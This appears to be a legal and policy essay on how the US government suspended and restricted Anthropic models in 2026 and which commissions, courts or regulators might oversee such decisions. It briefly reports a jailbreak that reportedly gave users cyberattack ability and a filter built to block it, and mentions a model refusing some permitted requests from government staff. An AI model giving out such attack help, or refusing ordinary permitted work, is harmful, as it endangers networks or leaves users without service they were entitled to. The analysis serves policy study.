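Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday, June 12, and the two sides disagree about what followed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a senior official who said the company did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order, and they said its response had damaged their trust. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in the first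 call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before the company could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report. The order covered foreign citizens living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, but exempted lawful permanent residents. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported,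 but he did not set out the evidence for this.

The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka observed that the company could have limited the shutdown if it had not chosen, for privacy reasons, to forgo collecting nationality data. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

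Technical staff from the company met Commerce officials on June 15. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent him twelve questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other companies' models had the same capability, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide.

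On June 26 Lutnick let listed trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's account, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

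The export order covered two models, but it ended with promises about later ones. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's letter of June 30 recorded Anthropic's promises to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The company also agreed to tell officials about malicious use, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, and the department kept the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In a post, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with tests and a share of its computing power.

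### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legal basis was plausible but untested. The letter cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a BIS regulation on exports that foreign military intelligence might use. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm knew of no precedent for using the BIS regulation, which names particular countries, to restrict every foreign person.

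A larger doubt is whether using a model remotely counts as an "export". Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. The rule fits fairly well if a foreign engineer gets a copy of the model weights. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as outside its control. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

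Officials could reply that a determined user can extract some of the model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak by analogy with ordinary programs. An expert can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet BIS does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

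Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers the government a better argument. Export regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. This would justify restricting dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, officials would also have to show that the company's filters could not reliably stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

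The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

IEEPA would probably not have been a safer choice. The president would have needed a declared emergency that fitted the facts, and the one already in force for communications technology deals mainly with foreign products entering the United States. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials might also cover a model's answers.

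Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block. If the executive can lift an order when a lawsuit threatens it, the executive and the next company affected may never learn whether the order was lawful.

### Speed and secrecy against a statutory process

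The government's best argument for speed is that a mistaken suspension is easier to reverse than the harm from waiting. A company can switch a hosted model back on, but officials can't undo the damage if they wait while a foreign intelligence service uses it to break into a power grid or a bank. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* puts the case in similar terms, as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. David Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak gave users the working equivalent of a cyberweapon.

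Officials also have reasons for secrecy. A public explanation of the jailbreak could have helped others use it. A partner such as Amazon might hesitate to report the next flaw if its findings became public within hours. Compliance with the June order on testing is voluntary, so the government may need some way to act when a developer will not cooperate. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure.

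Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt nearly every new release. After further tests, it said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same attack demonstration.

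If those tests are right, the suspension denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere, and it took away a tool that network defenders were using. But Anthropic ran the tests and had a great deal of money at stake, since it had filed confidentially on June 1 to sell shares to the public. It reported that CAISI considered both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler said that the order rested on the government's own risk assessment and pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders reconcile the two statements.

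Some critics suspected a pretext, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate dispute. Some evidence against this is that officials asked OpenAI in the same month to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied, but called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

The reasons for secrecy apply mostly to the public. Anthropic could not repair a flaw without knowing what it was, and Amazon had already written the report. Officials could have sent Anthropic that report with the letter and given Congress a classified version without helping any attacker.

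### The same facts under other rules

Suppose Congress had created an AI commission with five seats and a quorum of three, and that only the commission could suspend a model. On June 12 officials would have taken Amazon's findings to the commissioners. Three of them could have met by video that evening, watched a demonstration and heard from Anthropic. If Fable 5 really was giving foreign spies a new weapon, this process would have delayed its suspension by some hours, or by a weekend if the members wanted tests. With only two members in office, the commission could not have suspended the model at all. Congress could reduce the delay by letting any two commissioners order a 48-hour halt, which would be less open to presidential pressure than giving that power to the chair.

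If the threat was a pretext, officials would have had to persuade three commissioners, who could ask why GPT-5.5 was still available. Under *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire commissioners who resisted, but he would gain no votes until the Senate confirmed their replacements.

When the executive alone decides, as in June, officials can stop a model within hours of learning about a danger. They don't have to wait for a commission to be staffed, get security clearance or become available. This is the strongest rule against a real attack, provided the officials understand what they have been shown.

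This rule protects least against suspensions ordered on a pretext. A president could order one just before a company's share sale, or during a contract dispute, and lift it in return for concessions. The company would have a strong incentive to settle, because it would lose customers each day it was offline and a court may take weeks to rule. Voters and members of Congress could object only if they knew about the order, and in June Lutnick's letter became public only because someone leaked it to the press four days later. Officials acting in good faith could also misjudge a jailbreak. Nobody would be required to check their reasoning, and admitting the mistake would embarrass them.

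A confirmation deadline combines the two rules. The executive could suspend a model at once, but the suspension would end after a fixed number of days unless the commission voted to continue it. American surveillance law already works this way. In an emergency, the attorney general may authorize wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days and stop the wiretap if the court refuses.

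The June controls lasted 18 days, so under a 30-day deadline they would have ended before the commission had to vote. A three-day deadline would have expired on Monday, June 15, the day the company's technical staff met officials at Commerce. A seven-day deadline, ending on June 19, would probably have given the commission time to read Amazon's report, have CAISI repeat the test on Fable 5 and on rival models, and question both sides. The commissioners could then have confirmed the order, let it lapse, or narrowed it, for instance by restoring the model once a new classifier was in place.

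In a real emergency, this rule allows action on the first day as quickly as executive control would. On the seventh day, however, a divided or understaffed commission might let a sound order lapse. Congress could require that a federal judge hear the case if the commission lacks a quorum, so that a dangerous model would be neither released nor suspended indefinitely because the commission could not act.

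If an order is issued on a pretext, the rule limits the harm to a week, though even a week can be expensive. The statute should therefore bar a second order based on the same evidence. It could also follow section 108 and require the government to compensate the company for its losses if the commission refuses to confirm the order. Taxpayers would pay, but officials would at least have to explain the expense to Congress.

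As with the supermajority on Hastings-Woodhouse's board, the law should measure the vote against the total number of seats. If a majority of those present were enough, a president facing a 3–2 defeat could dismiss two opponents and win 2–1. The week should start when the company receives the order, and the executive should have to give the commissioners its evidence within a day or so. Otherwise it could use up most of the week before they saw anything.

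A deadline would also change the bargaining. In June Anthropic could not know when the order would end, so it had reason to offer a lot. Under a seven-day limit, it could have waited for the vote if it thought the evidence was weak. The two sides might still settle before a vote, perhaps on terms that go well beyond the original danger. Congress could require them to file any settlement with the commission, which would approve or strike out any promises about future models.

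None of this would work if a president who expected the commission to refuse could use another statute instead, for example by ordering another is-informed letter. Anthropic's draft bill would prevent this by leaving every suspension to a judge. That may be too broad, because BIS has a good reason to stop a company from shipping model weights to a foreign army. Congress could leave exports of weights with BIS and apply the commission's deadline to any order that cuts off a model's ordinary users, whichever statute officials cite.

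## Military demands: exemptions, compulsory orders and supplier bans

In June 2026 the government wanted Anthropic to stop offering two models. That February, the Pentagon had wanted to use the company's technology more freely than Anthropic would allow, and had threatened either to compel the company to comply or to ban it as a supplier. A civilian regulator might have no say in such a dispute, because Congress can exempt military work from the law the regulator enforces, the president can order a supplier to deliver, and the Pentagon can threaten the supplier's other business.

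### Exemptions written into the law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defense or national-security purposes. A company that sells the same system to an army and a hospital must still comply with the Act, but the army may use the system for defense without following the Act's rules. European legislators justified the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. These are serious reasons, but the exclusion also lets a developer take a system outside the Act by building a separate version for defense ministries alone.

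Section 110 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1954 contains a similar exemption, which lets the defense department acquire and use reactors without a license if the president has authorized them. The Navy therefore runs its submarine reactors without NRC licenses, although it has sent new designs to the NRC for advice. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Army to have a reactor that it regulates itself running at a domestic base by September 30, 2028. Congress wrote the exemption when the main military reactors were for ships, but it can now cover a power plant on land.

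The gaps in the pending AI bills would work much like exemptions. The FRONTIER Act's audits would not cover a military laboratory that sold nothing, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a model built only for the Pentagon's own use. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's federal contract, so the Pentagon could in effect create its own exemption through the terms it sets when it buys a model.

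### Compulsory orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. If the president considers an order necessary for national defense, Title I lets him require any company capable of filling it to accept it and fill it before other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Willfully disobeying is a crime with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

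The Act defines materials and services broadly enough that the president could probably order access to an existing AI model. He would have a weaker case for ordering the company to drop its conditions of use. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its regulations generally let a supplier that treats its customers alike reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Officials could argue that a model without two contractual limits is the same product, while the company could reply that the limits are part of its regular terms.

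An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks would go further, because it would require engineers to make something the company has never sold and may have decided not to make. The company could also argue that the government was compelling speech by dictating what the model says.

In 2023, President Biden used a different part of the Act to issue an order requiring developers to report on large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers are temporary and, at the time of the February dispute, were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A president could issue a compulsory order after that date only if Congress renewed them.

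### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national-security customers. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

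That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and officials asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not safe for either use, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

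Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

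The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency in a social-media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. By February 28, within a day of Trump's post, the NRC, which Congress had designed to be independent, had followed the order and denied a request to authorize a Claude model because its use was "strictly prohibited".

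The formal findings came afterwards. On March 2 Michael wrote a four-page memorandum arguing that the Pentagon would have to rely on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3 under two procurement laws: section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the Pentagon's national-security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and no known designation of an American company.

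Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because challenges to designations under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In the California case, Lin blocked the presidential ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on March 26. On April 8, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active war.

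Lin's August ruling went mostly in Anthropic's favor. She held that section 3252 covers adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

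Lin also found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before they acted. She saw a contradiction in officials threatening to compel Anthropic as an essential supplier, then banning it as a danger days later. The Pentagon could answer that depending on an essential supplier is most dangerous when the supplier is unreliable, but this doesn't explain why Michael was still trying to reach a deal with Anthropic after the designation. Lin rejected the claims against some agencies and Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

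On September 25 the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that this includes building restrictions into a model through training. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority did not disagree with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower.

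The two courts disagreed about motive. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Washington majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company spoke publicly about AI safety. Lin had used the continued negotiations as evidence that officials did not fear sabotage. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections later.

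Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let officials designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions they disliked. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

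For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company says the Pentagon's security-risk designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

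### The argument about a veto

The Pentagon's main argument is that the elected president and Congress, to whom military officers answer, should decide how the country fights. It holds that a supplier run by Amodei, whom nobody elected, should not be able to forbid a use that Congress has made lawful. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other vendors would never hold a veto over it. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic refused, so it saw the dispute as one of principle.

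It also has the practical argument that a military with many AI suppliers can't plan reliably if each forbids different uses, and that someone has to decide during an operation what counts as "mass surveillance". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Training adds to this risk because it may lead a model to refuse tasks the contract allows, and a commander may discover this only in the field. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

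Anthropic agrees that the military should make military decisions. Amodei said the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company argued that it knew how its models fail and that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal decisions. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not anticipate AI, which can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. A use can therefore be lawful only because Congress has not yet considered it.

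Anthropic also denies that it holds a veto. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see what users ask, change the model or shut it off. Its two limits were promises it asked the department to make, and the department could refuse and buy from someone else. A business can normally decide what it will sell and on what terms, and may have good reasons not to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

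The Pentagon is persuasive on who should command the armed forces, but Anthropic is also persuasive that a company need not supply its product for every lawful purpose. The department could have kept its authority by changing suppliers. It replied that this would not address subcontractors' use of Claude, and the Washington court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system.

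### What a commission would have changed

Congress could give an AI commission no authority over military use, just as it gave the NRC none over naval reactors. The commission would license the public version of Claude and have no role in Claude Gov, so the events of February would have gone much as they did. Hegseth would still have made the decision, three days after his ultimatum. Anthropic could have challenged him only in court, where it waited 17 days for its first ruling and more than six months for the Washington court's decision. The public learned about the dispute largely because both sides talked about it, and might never have known if Anthropic had quietly accepted the new terms. Even Anthropic did not see the full written determination until after it had sued.

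This design makes responsibility clear, and no commander has to wait for a commissioner. But the commission should be able to protect a developer's civilian business. The statute could bar officials from delaying a civil license because a developer won't sell to the military, and could limit any supplier ban to military work. Hegseth's order against all commercial activity with Anthropic had no legal basis, but law firms were suggesting that defense contractors reconsider their ties to the company before Lin blocked the order.

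A commission could instead have authority over a model's safety but not its use. The commission's engineers would test every version before the Pentagon received it, check that the weights were secure and look for hidden behavior. They would report which kinds of tasks the model could perform reliably, and the defense secretary would decide whether to use it.

In this case, the commission could have checked Michael's most alarming claim. On March 17 he told the California court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models, he discussed only the risk from updated versions. Engineers with access to the Pentagon's systems could probably have determined within days, before Hegseth signed anything, whether Anthropic could reach the deployed models. A full test of a new model might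 take several weeks, so the statute would need to set a deadline and let the secretary proceed without the result in an emergency. The commission could publish its conclusion and send the classified evidence to Congress.

The commission would have been less help with the two uses Anthropic refused. It could measure how often Claude misidentifies a target, but the acceptable error rate depends on the weapon, the battlefield and what a human soldier would have done. This makes safety hard to separate from strategy, a problem Hastings-Woodhouse's board also has. Mass surveillance is harder still, because Claude might do it very reliably, and Anthropic objected partly because it thought the law allowed too much, which is outside the remit of a commission limited to safety.

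This design also needs a rule that protects developers who obey the commission. If a license required a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, the Pentagon could perhaps treat training the model to refuse as a supply-chain risk under the Washington court's reading of "manipulate". Congress should exclude commission-required restrictions from the definition of supply-chain risk, and bar officials from punishing a company for refusing a use that the commission has found unsafe. The Pentagon could still stop buying from the company.

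The third design is a liaison body modeled on the 1946 Military Liaison Committee. Officials from the Pentagon and the commission would meet regularly to try to settle disputes. Unlike in 1946, both sides would have the same right to appeal unresolved disputes to the president. Congress could set a time limit of, say, ten days, during which the Pentagon could not ban the supplier or issue a compulsory order unless the president certified that an attack or military operation made the delay dangerous.

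Trump would probably have sided with Hegseth, since he had announced his own ban first. But ten days might have been enough for a settlement, because Michael still thought on March 4 that the two sides were very close. The delay would also have given someone other than the contract negotiator time to assess the risk. An appeal would be most useful under a president who had not yet made up his mind, like Truman in the spring of 1948. Liaison meetings would normally be private, so the statute should require the president to send Congress his written reasons and the commission's advice, and to publish an unclassified version within about 30 days.

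The safety design seems the best of these for most disputes, with the appeal kept for compulsory orders and supplier bans. But Congress can decide by statute whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale, and neither commissioners nor a company should have the final word on that. Congress can also set conditions for autonomous weapons. If it set such limits, a contract for "all lawful uses" would include them, and they would apply to every supplier, including those that had never asked for any.

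## Oversight bodies outside the national executive

After *Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss any federal commissioner who licenses or suspends AI models. Congress could still give part of the work to people the president can't fire, such as its own members, federal judges, state officials or private auditors. The president has even less power over foreign regulators and international agencies. But most of these overseers depend on the executive for something, often secret information.

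### A committee of Congress

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, existed from 1946 to 1977 and oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for most of that time. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) cites a study that called it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. Every bill on atomic energy went to this one committee, and both houses usually passed what it recommended with few changes.

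The committee's power came largely from what it knew. The 1946 Act required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many atomic weapons the military had only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

If an AI committee had held the same right in June 2026, officials would have had to promptly send it Amazon's findings and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Its members would not have needed a leak to learn what the letter contained.

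The Joint Committee could also intervene before officials acted. From 1951 the AEC had to submit any plan to exchange restricted data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days. Congress later extended this requirement to other decisions, such as what information to classify. During the wait, Congress could block the proposal without the president's agreement, a power known as a legislative veto. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee often got its way just by threatening to use it.

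The committee seldom used this influence to make the nuclear program more cautious. Its members favored nuclear power, and from late 1949 they pressed a hesitant AEC to expand. In 1960 one of them, Representative Craig Hosmer, complained that committee members and AEC commissioners had only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of who decided which policies. By 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other members of Congress struggled to object because they couldn't see the secret data. An AI committee could easily attract legislators who admire the industry or have its data centers in their districts, so Congress should probably limit how long anyone serves on it.

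Congress could not copy the legislative veto today, because the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had decided that Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, could stay in the country, but a statute let either house of Congress overrule them. In 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people. The Court held that the House had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, which amounted to making law. To make law, both houses must pass a measure and present it to the president, who can veto it.

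Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the House had acted as a court by judging six particular people, without a hearing or fixed rules. His objection would apply strongly to an AI committee that voted on one company's model. Justice Byron White dissented, warning that the ruling doomed nearly 200 similar provisions and left Congress with no good way to control the powers it delegates.

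Congress can still require officials to report a decision and wait before carrying it out. But it can block the decision only by passing a law over the president's likely veto, as it must to end a declared emergency. Congress could avoid this problem by setting itself the kind of confirmation deadline suggested for a commission. If every emergency order against a model expired after 30 days unless Congress passed a law to extend it, either house could end an order by doing nothing, though deadlock would also let a sound order lapse.

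When the U.S. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, it required the energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the ordinary committees that oversee them informed instead. It placed a similar duty on the Defense and State Departments for the national-security side of nuclear technology. A comparable clause for frontier AI would be easy to write but hard to enforce against an unwilling president. For example, a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after two years of litigation.

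### A judge who must approve a halt

Powell's reasoning supports leaving decisions about individual companies to the courts, as Anthropic's draft bill would. Federal judges serve for life unless a majority of the House impeaches them and two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, so a court need not be much slower than a commission.

But a judge can't open a case, so if only the Commerce Department can ask for a halt, a president who wants a dangerous model to stay in use can tell the department not to ask. The court would then protect developers from the president, but not the public when the president and a developer agree. This might well happen with a model that the military was using.

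Congress could let state attorneys general bring cases under the oversight statute. They already enforce some federal laws, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, and the president can't dismiss them. They would sometimes bring weak cases to win votes, so the statute would need to set a high standard of evidence. They might also lack the security clearance to see that evidence.

Secret hearings are another difficulty. The special court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents normally hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it received more than 33,000 applications and rejected 11. The judges scrutinized applications more than that low rejection rate implies, since the presiding judge told senators in 2013 that the government had substantially changed about a quarter of its recent applications after the court raised questions. In 2015 Congress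 told the court to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases. A court for AI would need such lawyers and its own technical experts whenever the developer could not see all the evidence.

### State regulators

State officials can act without federal approval, as California's elected attorney general did when suing OpenAI in November. State legislatures have also passed laws on frontier AI while bills in Congress have stalled.

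On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on outside assessment. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces how legislators changed the first. The earliest version would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer would have started any resulting lawsuit with a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Legislators later replaced this plan with a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for auditors and created procedures for suspending them.

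The final law has no commission, and CalMatters' summary of it no longer mentions the presumption. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints, must take steps to select and regulate IVOs, which are outside assessors like those in the FRONTIER Act. The IVOs will send annual reports to the agency and the legislature, starting at least a year after they are designated. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary, so a developer can decline an assessment.

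According to CIO Dive, the second bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An early draft in the California Legislature would have barred auditors from retaliating against employees who reported wrongdoing. Neither bill gives the state its own inspector.

Other state laws put more pressure on developers. California's 2025 law requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state can seek fines if they don't. The act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints with the state senate's consent. These laws can reveal dangers, but they don't require a developer to get permission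 before releasing a model.

State regulators would have had little influence over the disputes of February and June. They can't regulate how the Pentagon uses a model, and the federal executive decides whether they may see classified evidence. Congress can also preempt (override) state laws by passing a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge such laws in court.

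Congress could set one national standard for models and still let state officials receive incident reports and sue over violations. This would address the fair concern of preemption's supporters that a developer, which releases the same model in all 50 states, could face 50 sets of rules. If Congress instead preempted the state laws before creating a federal regulator, the state officials who can act now would lose their authority with no one to take over.

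### Private regulators and the mildest auditor

The first version of California's SB 813 resembled a proposal by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. He proposes that a public commission license several private regulators, each with its own standards. A developer could choose one and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model could not bring tort claims against the developer for injuries or property damage. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

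A private regulator can hire specialists at market salaries and change its tests without federal rulemaking, and a president can't dismiss its staff. It could also work across state lines, and Ball thinks it could work across national borders more easily than a government could.

Because the developers choose their regulator, they may choose the least demanding one. A similar problem arose before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. The official inquiry found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

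Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's license, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. A careful company would avoid a lax regulator, because another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits. This incentive is clever, but it weakens as more developers use the same regulator. If four of the five leading developers shared one and a single developer caused a disaster, revocation would also punish the other three, which might have done nothing wrong, and all four would lobby against it. Ball admits that revocation is a "blunt instrument". The commission's threat would be more credible if it could also fine the regulator or replace its managers.

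The scheme also depends on who sits on the commission. Ball would reserve some seats for the heads of agencies such as NIST and let Congress and the president choose the other members. The president can already dismiss most agency heads. The members chosen by Congress raise a different problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that appointees of congressional leaders could not enforce federal election law. The same rule would probably apply to a federal commission that granted and revoked licenses. If so, the president could appoint and remove every member, and might use the commission to shut down a private regulator that had refused to certify a favored company. A state could adopt the plan without this problem, since the federal rule on appointments doesn't bind state governments.

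### The European Commission's AI Office

The European Union already has a regulator of frontier models that the US president does not appoint. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, test a model and ask for access to its source code. If a model poses a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can require the developer to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

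These powers are stronger than those in most of the American bills, and they apply to American companies that offer models in Europe. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model. But the Commission has had the powers for only about four months, so it is not yet clear whether it would order a leading American developer to withdraw a model.

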